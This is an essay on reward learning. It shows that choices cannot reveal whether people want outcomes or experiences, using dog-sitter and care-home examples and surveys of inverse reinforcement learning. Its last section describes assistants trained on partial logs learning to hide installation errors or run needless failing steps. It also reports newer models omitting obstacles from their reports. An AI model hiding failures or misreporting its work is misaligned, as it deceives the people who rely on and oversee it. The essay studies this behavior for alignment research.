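# Why ordinary behavior cannot show whether people want outcomes or experiences

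## Rewards over outcomes and rewards over experiences

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from her choices, usually so that it can act for her later. The system produces a reward function, a rule that assigns each situation a number, with higher numbers for situations she wants more. The system's designer decides what counts as a situation. It can be a state of the world (the stove is off) or a state of her mind (she believes the stove is off). In ordinary life, the two go together so reliably that her choices are consistent with wanting either one, and a system that only observes her choices can't determine which she wants.

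A woman is going abroad for a week and has to leave her dog with a sitter. One sitter charges $30 a day and mostly keeps the dog indoors. Another charges $45, takes the dog on two long walks and sends a photo from each. She books the $45 sitter. She may want the dog to get its walks, or she may want nice photos and peace of mind for the week. Either motive explains the booking, and either will keep explaining her bookings for years, as long as she gets photos only when the dog is walked.

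Suppose she hands the arrangements to a very capable AI assistant. If she wants the dog walked, the assistant should look for the most dependable dog walker, even one who never remembers to send a photo. If she wants the photos and the peace of mind, it would be cheaper to book the $30 sitter and generate fake photos. Most people will feel sure they know which plan she'd pick, and they're probably right, but they can't have learned it from her bookings.

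### World states, observations and beliefs

The standard vocabulary for this comes from the partially observable Markov decision process, a model of an agent (any decision-maker) that has to act without seeing everything that matters. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets out the model for AI researchers. The world state is how things are, whether or not anyone perceives them. An observation is what reaches the agent's senses. A belief assigns a probability to each possible world state, and the agent revises these probabilities as observations come in.

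In their small example, a robot is in a row of four squares. The third square is a goal that the robot would recognize on arrival, and the other three look identical. The robot first gives each look-alike square a probability of one third. It tries to step east, which works nine times in ten, and doesn't see the goal. Its belief shifts to 0.10 for the first square and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. At every moment, the world state is the one square the robot is in.

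In this model the reward R belongs to world states and actions. But the robot can't see the world state, so it has to plan with an average, weighting the reward of each state s by its belief b(s):

ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) · R(s, a)

Kaelbling and colleagues noticed that this looks odd because the robot seems to be "rewarded for merely believing" that things are good. They answer that the robot updates its beliefs with a correct model of the world and of its own senses, so the average equals the true expected reward. The same is true of the dog owner, but only if her beliefs are accurate. Say a walked dog is worth 10 to her and an unwalked one 0. If she is 90% confident that the dog has been walked, and is right nine times out of ten when she feels that way, her reward averages 9 whether it is calculated from the actual walks or from her confidence.

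An outcome-based reward, R_out(s), scores world states. An experience-based reward, R_exp(e), scores the person's experiences, whether or not they match the world. A mixed reward is a weighted sum, w · R_out(s) + (1 − w) · R_exp(e), with w between 0 and 1. Robotics has a precedent for this form. *Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees* (2023) writes reward as a part that depends on the belief plus a part that depends on the state, although the belief part typically rewards information and so has little to do with comfort.

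Rewards over beliefs also can't always be rewritten as rewards over world states. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) points out that some decision problems defined over beliefs have a best policy that isn't the best policy for any problem defined over world states. One possible reason is that ρ is linear in b, so it always values a fifty-fifty belief at the midpoint between the two certainties. Someone who can't stand not knowing might value that belief less than either certainty.

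"Experience" is also an ambiguous word. It can mean sensory input (the photo on her phone), belief (she thinks the dog has been out), or felt pleasure (how good it feels to think about that). Any of these can occur without another. She might look at a genuine photo and suspect it's an old one. A friend's phone call might convince her without a photo. A glass of wine at the hotel might cheer her up while she is still certain that the dog is stuck indoors.

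AI researchers have encountered the same distinctions in artificial agents. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes rewards based on an agent's history of observations from rewards based on its belief states, and warns that a belief-based reward promotes the intended task only if the belief states represent progress on it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) discusses the "delusion box", an imagined device that alters an agent's observations before they reach it, and compares it with wireheading, a term that goes back to rats that neglected eating to activate a wire to their brains' pleasure centers. The comparison is a bit loose here, because the box supplies false input, while the wire supplies pleasure and leaves the input alone. An assistant serving the dog owner's sensory input would forge photos, whereas one serving her pleasure might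 ignore the dog and order the wine.

Both kinds of reward are used to explain the dog owner's choices, not to judge what is good for her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) stresses that expected utility theory, the usual mathematics of consistent choice, does not specify which preferences are acceptable. Whether her bookings show that she wants a comfortable false belief is a separate question from whether that belief would harm her.

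### From choices to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behavior. It is the reverse of planning, which starts with a reward and works out what to do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the problem into parts. An inference system needs a description of the environment: the possible states, the available actions, and the probability that each action leads to each state. It also needs a behavioral model, which is an assumption about how a person with a given reward would act. It then looks for a reward under which the model's predictions match the person's actual behavior.

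*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the common version of the search, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes spent in traffic. The system guesses some weights, computes how a person with those weights would behave, and totals how much of each feature she would accumulate. If real people accumulate more of a feature than the simulated person does, the system raises that feature's weight. It repeats this process until the totals match.

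The largest published application of this method that Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Safety is among the things drivers trade off against distance and traffic. Google doesn't need to know whether drivers want to be safe or to feel safe, because a route planner cannot make a dangerous road feel safe.

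The other main method is learning from comparisons, which developers use to fine-tune chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple form of it, in which a person looks at two sequences of events and picks the one she prefers. The system collects many such picks, fits a reward function so that the total reward of each sequence predicts them, then trains an AI model to earn a high total.

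Both methods usually assume noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann rationality. Better options win more often, with a probability that depends on how much better they are:

P(a over b) = σ(β(V(a) − V(b))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

V is the total reward the person expects from an option, and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. At β = 0, she picks at random. If one option is better by one unit, she picks it about 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% of the time at β = 3. As β grows without limit, her chance of picking the better option approaches 100%.

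What the noise stands for is open to interpretation. Economists arrive at the same formula by supposing that she makes no mistakes at all and responds to considerations that the analyst can't see, as Rawat and Rust explain. Hardly anyone thinks the formula is literally true. Tan and colleagues object that human errors are often systematic, as with framing effects and loss aversion, where the formula allows only for random ones. Skalse and Abate add that some mild errors in a system's assumptions, for instance about how heavily the person discounts the future, can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. (A wrong model of how people choose is a problem in its own right, on top of the one here.)

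The formula for the dog owner's V accepts either kind of reward. V is the reward she expects from the dog's week if her reward is outcome-based, and from her own week if it's experience-based. In both cases, she computes V from the beliefs she holds when she books. People can only act on their beliefs, but it doesn't follow that their beliefs are what they care about, because someone who cares only about the dog still has to consult her beliefs about the dog.

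### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

A reward function is identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out. If someone books the better of two options 73% of the time, the choice formula implies that β times the difference in value is log(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. If β is known, enough comparisons reveal the difference in value between any two options. Lang and colleagues cite the resulting theorem that, with complete observation and unlimited data, comparisons determine the total reward of every possible sequence of events, up to a single added constant.

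Behavior nearly always leaves the rewards partly undetermined, but much of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding a constant to all the rewards raises every option equally, and doubling all the rewards while halving β leaves every probability in the formula unchanged.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function Φ over states, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over two steps the additions come to

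γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

and the middle state drops out. A bonus for reaching the park gets paid back on leaving it. Over a long enough path only −Φ(s₀) survives, which is the same for every plan that begins in the same place, so the best plan doesn't change. That holds in any environment. Rawat and Rust describe a version where it fails: if the analyst averages Φ(s′) over the old transition probabilities and writes the average into the reward for each action, the shaped reward reproduces the old behavior and goes wrong when the probabilities change.

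*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test that covers all of these cases. Ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer in that use. A system that copies the dog owner's past bookings will choose the $45 sitter whether the owner wants outcomes or experiences. The ambiguity is therefore harmless for that system, but not for the assistant that can generate photos.

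We can describe each situation by a pair: what happened to the dog and what the owner experienced. If sitters are always honest, the only pairs that occur are "walked, with photos" and "not walked, without photos". A system given comparisons between these pairs can learn only how much better the first is than the second. The pair "not walked, with photos" never occurs. An outcome-based reward gives it a low number, an experience-based reward gives it a high one, and a mixed reward can put it anywhere in between, yet all three fit the data equally well. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that behavior does not constrain the reward for impossible transitions.

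Skalse and Abate show that for a noisily rational person, the remaining ambiguity about the reward causes no problems if the system uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it. If the transition probabilities change even slightly, this guarantee no longer holds. For any observed behavior, the rewards that fit it can then lie as far apart in the new environment as the distance measure allows. This is a worst case over all possible reward functions, including absurd ones, so it doesn't show that learned rewards never carry over. But neither "she wants the dog walked" nor "she wants to believe the dog was walked" is absurd, and the assistant's new ability is the kind of change that makes these two rewards lead to different behavior.

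New environments are hard to avoid because they're the main reason to infer a reward. If nothing were going to change, copying people's behavior would be enough. Economists estimated the preferences of Danish car owners under a very high tax on new cars to predict behavior under a lower tax, for which there was little historical record. People want a capable assistant for much the same reason, to do things they couldn't do themselves.

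As of 2026, there are only partial remedies. Rawat and Rust survey one that assumes the reward of some reference action is known in every state, an assumption they call "far from innocuous". A more promising remedy is to observe the same person in two environments. If the transition probabilities differ enough between them, her behavior in both together identifies the reward up to a constant.

For the dog owner, the environments "differ enough" only if the second includes a separating case, a choice for which the two kinds of reward predict different behavior. She has to foresee, when she chooses, a mismatch between the walks and the photos. If some sitters secretly send fake photos but she doesn't suspect them, she still expects the walks and the photos to go together, and she books exactly as before.

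## Choosing a care home: the gap in numbers

Suppose a daughter chooses a care home for her father, and has to choose again whenever a home closes, a fee goes up or his health changes. Each time, she compares two homes. A learning system is given all her choices and used to test two hypotheses. The outcome hypothesis is that she wants her father to be well, and the experience hypothesis is that she wants to find him well when she visits.

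In this fictional example, her father being well is worth 10 to her under the outcome hypothesis, finding him well is worth 10 under the experience hypothesis, and anything else is worth 0. Her β is 1. She knows that one home would keep him well with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.6. If she wants outcomes, the better home's expected value is higher by Δ = 10 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 2, so she picks it with probability σ(βΔ) = σ(2) = 0.881.

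### When visits never mislead

If her visits always show his true condition, her chances of finding him well are also 0.8 and 0.6. The gap between the homes is again 2, so she again picks the better one with probability 0.881. A mixed reward with weight w has a gap of wΔ + (1 − w)Δ = Δ, so this probability is the same for every w.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Here every choice has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so the odds never change. If the system initially gives the outcome hypothesis four times the probability of the experience hypothesis, it will still do so after a million choices. A cleverer method of analysis won't help, because no estimator can tell two rewards apart when they give the data the same distribution, as *A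 Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) describes each option by a list of features and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. If some combination of the features has the same value for every option, the data may never reveal the reward along that combination. The daughter's homes have two features, the chance that her father is well and the chance that she finds him well. These chances are equal for every home, so the first minus the second is always zero. Raising w moves weight from the second feature to the first, and her choices can't reveal that change.

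### When visits sometimes mislead

Real visits can mislead. Her father might rally for an hour because she's there, or have a bad afternoon in a good month. Say her impression is wrong with probability ε, whatever his true condition, and she knows it. If a home keeps him well with probability p, she finds him well with probability

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

The first ε is the same for every home, so it cancels when she compares two of them. The expected difference in experience is therefore (1 − 2ε) times the difference in outcome.

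With ε = 0.01, her chances of finding him well are 0.794 and 0.598. Under the experience hypothesis, the better home is now ahead by 1.96, and she picks it with probability 0.877 instead of 0.881. The two hypotheses now give slightly different predictions.

Evidence adds up conveniently in nats, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If the outcome hypothesis is true, then with p = 0.8808 and q = 0.8765 each choice supplies on average

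p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≈ 0.000085 nats

Getting from even odds to 20 to 1 takes ln 20, or about 3 nats, of evidence, which requires roughly 35,000 choices. Even after that many, there's about a one in nine probability that the evidence favors the wrong hypothesis by chance.

One daughter will choose a care home far fewer than 35,000 times. A system could pool the choices of thousands of families, but that would require assuming that they all want the same thing.

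For small ε, the evidence per choice grows with the square of ε, so visits that mislead ten times as often need about a hundredth as many choices:

| How often visits mislead her | Picks the better home if she wants outcomes | Picks the better home if she wants experiences | Choices needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.881 | 0.881 | No number is enough |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 0.881 | 0.880 | 3.6 million |
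| 1 time in 100 | 0.881 | 0.877 | 35,000 |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.881 | 0.832 | 320 |

All of these figures assume that β is known, which it usually isn't. A daughter who wants experiences and has a β of 1/0.98, or about 1.02, makes the better choice with probability σ(1.02 × 1.96) = σ(2). A daughter who wants outcomes and has a β of 1 makes it with the same probability, and their probabilities also match for every other pair of homes. So if β is unknown, no number of choices can show whether a daughter wants outcomes or experiences.

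This is the trade-off between β and the size of the rewards. Bierlaire explains in *Choice with multiple alternatives* that the data identify only their product. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that a system can estimate β only with a calibration reward function, which means that the rewards behind some of the choices must already be known.

Knowing β isn't quite enough either. The system would also have to know that finding her father well is worth 10 to her and not 10.2, because at about 10.2 she would behave as if she valued his being well at 10. Skalse and colleagues prove that even when β is known, noisily rational behavior can't distinguish between rewards that differ by what they call S′-redistribution, which moves reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Going from "10 if he is well" to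 "about 10.2 if she finds him well" is a change of this kind, give or take a constant.

Statisticians call this collinearity. When a regression has two predictors with correlation r, the variance of each estimated coefficient is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if the predictors were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99 the factor is about 50, so a researcher needs about 50 times as much data for the same precision. At 0.999 the factor is about 500, and at 1 the two coefficients can't be estimated separately.

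If visits mislead 1 time in 100 at every home, the correlation across homes is exactly 1, rather than roughly 0.99, because the chance of finding him well is a straight-line function of the chance that he is well. The correlation falls below 1 only if visits are more revealing at some homes than at others. Amin and colleagues have a similar result for their setting, in which the error bound is inversely proportional to the "spread" of the options, a measure of how much they vary in the direction in which they vary least.

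### Better care on nights she never hears about

Changing the options is much more efficient. Suppose two homes are identical in everything the daughter could notice on a visit, but one has a nurse sit with her father on his bad nights. He forgets these nights by morning, and the home never reports them. When she chooses, the daughter knows about the nurse and knows she'll never hear how any particular night went. If the nurse does her father as much good as choosing the better of the two earlier homes would have, βΔ is again 2.

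If she wants outcomes, she picks the home with the nurse with probability 0.881. If she wants to find him well on her visits, the homes are equal to her and she picks that home with probability 0.5. This is a separating case. If the outcome hypothesis is true, each choice now gives about 0.33 nats of evidence, so about nine choices are enough. If she picks the home with the nurse eight times out of nine, even odds become about 22 to 1 in favor of the outcome hypothesis. If the experience hypothesis is true, about seven choices are enough on average. An unknown β doesn't matter much here, because for someone who wants only good visits, β multiplies a difference in value of zero, so she picks at random however careful she is.

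The same choices can measure a mixed reward. The logarithm of her odds of picking the nurse is wβΔ, whereas in the ordinary choices (with visits that never mislead) it is βΔ for every w. Dividing one by the other gives w. If she picks the better ordinary home 88% of the time and the nurse 73% of the time, the logarithms are 2 and 1, and w is 0.5. So the ordinary choices, which were useless on their own, turn out to be good for calibration. (The system does have to know how much good the nurse does relative to the other differences between homes.)

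The prediction of 0.5 depends on what counts as the daughter's experience. She might pick the nurse because it comforts her, as she signs the contract, to believe that someone will sit with her father. This present-comfort explanation predicts much the same choices as the outcome hypothesis, so the nine choices don't count against it, though they do count against the idea that she only wants good visits.

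### Only a foreseen mismatch separates

The nurse example works because the daughter knows, when she chooses, that her father's nights and her impressions will come apart. Without that knowledge it would show nothing. The proof is short. Let P(s, e | a) be the probability that she assigns, at the time of choosing, to world state s together with experience e if she takes option a. The value of a to her is

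V(a) = Σ P(s, e | a) · [w · R_out(s) + (1 − w) · R_exp(e)]

If she expects no mismatch, P is positive only for pairs in which the experience fits the world state. For those pairs, both rewards are 10 if he is well and she finds him well, and 0 if he is unwell and she finds him unwell. The expression in brackets then equals R_out(s) whatever w is. V(a) and her choice probabilities are therefore the same for every w, and the likelihood ratio is 1. The calculation doesn't use the true probabilities of s and e, so this result holds however badly she is mistaken.

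People's choices can show whether they want outcomes or experiences only if they foresee a mismatch between the two, but foreseeing one isn't always enough. The daughter whose visits mislead her 1 time in 100 foresees a mismatch, but if β is unknown, her choice of care home still doesn't show which she wants.

A home might also deceive her. Its staff dress her father up and fuss over him on visiting days but neglect him the rest of the week. He is well there with probability 0.4, but she'll find him well with probability 0.8, and she thinks that is how likely he is to be well. The alternative is an honest home where both probabilities are 0.6. She picks the deceptive home with probability 0.881 whether she wants outcomes or experiences. So an observer who knew about the neglect and saw a contented daughter and a miserable father would still have no evidence that she cares only about her visits.

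A learning system can make this mistake too. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, and Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. A system built on it will model the daughter as knowing about the neglect. It will then calculate that she would pick the deceptive home with probability σ(−2) = 0.119 if she wanted outcomes and 0.881 if she wanted experiences. Each time she picks that home, the system multiplies the odds for the experience hypothesis by 7.4. After two such choices, its likelihood ratio is about 55, but the correct ratio is 1.

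*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) discusses the same error with a robot on a grid. A person wants the robot to reach a treasure quickly. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure, so she prefers to see it go left. A system that knows the true layout, and assumes that she does too, infers that she assigns a large reward to the left edge.

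Their remedy is to model her choice between two short sequences as depending on the rewards in each plus her own estimate of what will follow. The system learns the rewards and the estimates separately, so her false belief about the grid ends up in the estimates. They prove that under certain axioms the learned rewards match her goals. In the daughter's case, an approach like this could keep the system from mistaking the effects of her false beliefs for her values. It still couldn't determine w, because a deceived person's choices contain no information about it.

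Her fury on finding out wouldn't favor either hypothesis. Both predict it, since her father is unwell and she no longer finds him well. Her next choice would be informative, because she now knows that the visits were misleading. If she leaves him there when the alternative is a shabbier but honest home, that's evidence for the experience hypothesis.

The system therefore needs to know what the daughter expected, and her choices don't easily reveal it. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) shows that ordinary choice data can't identify a person's beliefs if how much she values things may depend on the state of the world. A possibility that she finds half as likely but cares about twice as much has the same influence on what she does. The problem is easier when the reward is known. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred what professional tennis players believe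 about their serves, on the reasonable assumption that the server wants to win the game. The daughter's reward is unknown, so the system has to learn her beliefs another way, such as by asking her whether she suspected anything.

### Choosing what she chooses between

If the right options are so informative, a system could try to arrange them. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study a learner that can place an agent in a series of environments and watch what it does in each. They distinguish two sources of ambiguity about the agent's rewards. Representational ambiguity comes from rescaling the rewards or adding a constant to all of them. It is harmless, and no experiment can remove it. Experimental ambiguity remains only until the learner sees the agent in an environment where two different rewards lead to different behavior.

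A learner free to set up any environment can provably remove the experimental ambiguity to any desired precision, using a number of environments that grows only logarithmically with the number of states. The learner first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states. It then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent.

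For the daughter, the best state is "well, and she finds him well" and the worst is "unwell, and she finds him unwell". Suppose she has to choose between "unwell, and she finds him well" and a gamble between the best and worst states. If she wants only outcomes, the first option is as bad as the worst state, so she'd accept any gamble to avoid it. If she wants only experiences, it's as good as the best state, so she'd refuse every gamble. If her reward is mixed, with weight w on outcomes, she is indifferent when the gamble's chance of the best state is 1 − w. Each choice halves the range where w could be, so ten choices would locate it to within a thousandth.

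That's far better than 35,000, but Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally in every environment. The daughter can do so only if she foresees that, in the home she is offered, her father will be unwell but she will always find him well. Their theorem also assumes no noise, so a real daughter would need more than ten choices.

They also test a learner that can change a 10-by-10 maze only by adding walls. One square is worth 10 to the simulated agent, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. When the learner saw only one maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged some square by more than 5 on average. After 25 mazes, picked one at a time to rule out as many rewards as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random.

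Choosing well among the available environments clearly helps, but a learner with limited powers can at most try every environment it has. If every available care home is honest and every visit revealing, the daughter's w will stay unknown even after she has seen them all. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that even unlimited feedback from human teachers in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous, depending on which differences between features are achievable there.

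Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved the result about two sufficiently different environments that Rawat and Rust survey. Their proof needs fewer environments than Amin and Singh's, partly because it assumes that agents are noisily rational with a known noise level, so the frequency of each choice shows how much better one option is than another. It also assumes that every state appears repeatedly in the data, so "unwell, and she finds him well" would have to appear repeatedly too. They warn that when the two environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated behavior can greatly change the solution, which is the collinearity problem again.

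### Simulated worlds with false memories

The most extreme version of this idea appears in the online essay *What is ambitious value learning?*, which considers whether an AI system could learn a person's utility function from her behavior well enough to act on it better than she could herself. To set practical obstacles aside, the essay assumes unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to put the person in any simulated environment "with fake memories of their life so far" and see what she does. It uses this setup to help define what an AI system should do and doesn't propose building it.

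Suppose a system puts the daughter in such a simulation. She remembers a father who needs care, sees brochures, visits homes and chooses one, but the father doesn't exist. The mismatch between her experiences and the world is about as large as it could be, yet her choice doesn't show whether she cares about the world, because she doesn't know about the mismatch. She picks the home where she thinks her father will be well, whether she wants him to be well or wants to find him well. The likelihood ratio is again 1, and running a billion simulated lives won't change it.

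In the comments on the essay, a reader also objects that someone with different life experiences would be a different person with different values. The essay's author suggests keeping the person's real memories and adding false ones only from the present onward. That might help with the worry about identity, but it makes no difference here, because the daughter would still take the simulation for real life.

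The proposal allows any simulated environment, including one where she knowingly chooses between a home with the night nurse and a home without. Her choices there would be informative for the same reason as in the real world. Unlike the real world, the simulation could offer her the choice nine times, each time as if it were the first. And because the experimenter wrote her memories, the experimenter has a good idea of what she expects, which is hard to learn from choices alone. But her choices would distinguish the hypotheses because only one home has the nurse, not because the world is simulated.

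The system could also tell her that she's in a simulation. A daughter who wants outcomes would then have no reason to prefer one home over another, since there would be no father there to protect, but one who wants experiences might still want pleasant visits. This would be a foreseen mismatch, but she might play along and choose as she would in real life, and then the system would learn little. People already choose between results they know they'll never see whenever they write a will or buy life insurance, so finding such choices doesn't require a simulation.

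## The software assistant that hides its errors

The daughter chooses a home before she knows how things will turn out, but the people whose feedback trains AI assistants mostly compare results afterward. They can often see only part of what happened. People who give a ChatGPT answer a thumbs-up, for instance, don't see the web pages the model read to write it. Lang and colleagues work out what a system can learn from such ratings.

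### A log with gaps

In the main example, an assistant has to install drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a software package that needs the drivers. The rater sees only a log of what the assistant's commands printed, not the computer itself. The assistant can discard a command's error messages by adding a short instruction to it. If CUDA then fails to install, the log contains only the output from installing the drivers, just as it would if the assistant had never tried to install CUDA.

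Working drivers are worth 1 to the rater and working CUDA is worth another 10. A failed installation costs her 5, and hiding the failure costs a further penalty r, which is 1 in the experiments. The return of a run is its total reward. Suppose that when a log mentions only the drivers, the rater thinks there's a 50% chance that it hides a failure:

| What the assistant does | What the log contains | True return, G | Return as it looks to the rater, G_obs |
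|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the drivers and stops | Drivers only | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA, fails, hides the error | Drivers only | −5 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA, fails, shows the error | Drivers and an error | −4 | −4 |
| Installs CUDA | Drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |

The last column comes from the rater's beliefs, which Lang and colleagues collect in a matrix B. It has a row for each possible log o and a column for each possible run s, and the entry B(s | o) is the probability that she gives to run s after reading log o. In the "drivers only" row, stopping and hidden failure each get 0.5 and every other run gets 0. Multiplying B by G gives her average for each log:

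(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

For "drivers only" this average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. If run s produces the log O(s), the rater sees the run's return as G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)). She compares logs by these averages, with the usual noise.

The standard training method treats her ratings as if she had seen the runs, so with enough ratings it learns G_obs instead of G. Say CUDA has an even chance of installing. An assistant that shows its errors averages 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and the rater's estimate is the same. An assistant that hides them averages only 3, but the rater's estimate is 4.5. Training therefore favors hiding errors unless the rater's suspicion of a "drivers only" log exceeds 5/(5 + r), or about 83%.

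A rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the assistant should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. But a rater who is 90% sure that a "drivers only" log means a failure was hidden will score that log at −4.4. Trying CUDA with errors visible scores −2.5 on average, so training favors attempting an installation that will probably fail, just to show that nothing is hidden. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call hiding errors deceptive inflation. They prove that if the standard method settles on a policy that isn't the best, that policy must involve at least one of the two. The policy looks at least as good to the rater as the best one but is actually worse, so the rater must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than the best policy.

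Current models leave out failures too. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, make these omissions much rarer. A user who reads a report with such an omission is in much the same position as the rater with her log, though these results don't show that raters with a limited view caused the omissions.

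### What unlimited ratings leave open

A better system would know B and know that the rater sees only the log. Even then, unlimited ratings might not be enough for it to work out what she wants. If β is known, the ratings determine B·G up to a constant, but different returns can have the same B·G.

A simpler assistant leaves a silent log both when an installation works and when it hides a failure. The rater takes a silent log to mean a 90% chance of success, which she values at +10, and a 10% chance of a hidden failure, which she values at −10. She therefore scores the log at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. The system can learn this score but not the two values behind it, because valuing success and hidden failure at 8 and 8, or at 0 and 80, would give the same score.

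The theorem of Lang and colleagues describes everything that remains open. A return function G̃ fits all the ratings if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ is in ker B ∩ im Γ

The constant c is harmless. The kernel of B, written ker B, contains every change to the return that averages to zero for every log. For example, changing the value of success from 10 to 8 and the value of hidden failure from −10 to 8 gives an average change of 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 18 = 0. The rater's scores stay the same, so we can't detect the change from her ratings.

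Γ (gamma) converts a reward function over states into a return function over runs by adding up the rewards of the states in each run, discounting later ones if necessary. Its image, im Γ, contains every return function that some set of state rewards can produce. The symbol ∩ means that G′ must be in both sets. Lang and colleagues call the overlap the ambiguity. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best. For example, an assistant that took hidden failures to be worth 80 would fail on purpose and hide it.

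Knowing B can therefore lead to a worse policy. In an example from Lang and colleagues, the standard method happens to find the best policy, but some of the returns that fit the ratings under the correct B lead to a bad one.

### The same ratings for facts and appearances

A rater who cared only about how the run looks to her would have the pair "8 and 8", because a silent log is worth 8 to her whatever happened on the computer. A rater who cares about what happened on the computer also gives a silent log 8, because 8 is her average over what might have happened.

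This isn't a quirk of the numbers. Lang and colleagues don't state the general result, but it follows from their definitions. Suppose that the rater's real return is G_obs, so that she has an experience-based reward. After reading log o, she averages G_obs over the runs that she considers possible:

(B·G_obs)(o) = Σ B(s | o) · (B·G)(O(s))

In their examples, Lang and colleagues assume that her beliefs are consistent with the log, meaning that she gives a positive probability only to runs that would have produced it. For all of those runs O(s) is simply o, so every term contains the same number, (B·G)(o). The probabilities add up to 1, and therefore

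B·G_obs = B·G

The two raters score every log identically and choose between any two logs with the same probabilities. A rater with a mixed reward does so too, since her return is a weighted average of G and G_obs. (The proof needs each run to produce only one log. If a run can produce several, we can count the log as part of the run, and the argument goes through.)

The theorem includes G_obs among the returns that fit only if G_obs is also in im Γ, meaning that some set of state rewards adds up to it. Lang and colleagues note in an appendix that such a set doesn't always exist. It does exist for the assistant with the silent log, because each run can be treated as a single state with its own reward.

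State rewards can also produce G_obs for CUDA. The totals match the last column of the table if the starting state gets −3, working drivers 1, working CUDA 13, a visible failure −2 and a hidden failure 0. But this depends on an assumption that Lang and colleagues make to keep the algebra short, that the rater is equally suspicious of an empty log and one that mentions only the drivers. If the two suspicions differ, no set of state rewards produces G_obs.

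In the second example, an assistant installs the programming language Python and then, optionally, a library called NumPy. The default log records only NumPy's errors, so a silent log can mean that NumPy installed or that the assistant skipped it. Other runs have logs with only one possible meaning, and those runs determine the value of skipping. The system can then use the score of a silent log to work out the value of installing NumPy without errors. The ambiguity is therefore zero, and by the theorem the ratings determine G.

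The ratings still don't show that the rater cares about the computer. A rater who cares only about how the logs look to her would give the same ratings, because B·G_obs = B·G holds whether or not G_obs is in im Γ. The system excludes her only because it assumes from the start that returns are sums of state rewards. This assumption is an inductive bias, and a rather arbitrary one for this purpose, since whether it allows G_obs depends on details like how suspicious she is of an empty log. If she does care only about appearances, the system will infer the wrong return without detecting the error.

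### Four tests with a simulated rater

Lang and colleagues tried both methods on a simulated rater in four settings where the standard method goes wrong. The improved method used the correct B. Each method learned from the rater's exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of runs, and all ten repetitions produced the same policy.

| Setting | Standard method | Method that models the rater's beliefs |
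|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs 50% of the time; rater's suspicion of a hidden failure is 50% | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA installs 10% of the time; rater's suspicion is 90% | Tries CUDA with errors showing | Stops after the drivers (best) |
| NumPy installs 50% of the time; rater is 90% confident that silence means success | Skips NumPy | Installs NumPy with the default log (best) |
| NumPy installs 50% of the time; rater is 10% confident that silence means success | Installs NumPy with a long log she doesn't want | Installs NumPy with the default log (best) |

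Modeling the rater's limited view gave the best policy in three of the four settings. The exception was one of the two CUDA settings, and Lang and colleagues attribute it to the remaining ambiguity. The other CUDA setting is also ambiguous, and they attribute the success there to luck. The theory therefore explains only the successes in the two NumPy settings, where the assumption about state rewards had already removed the ambiguity.

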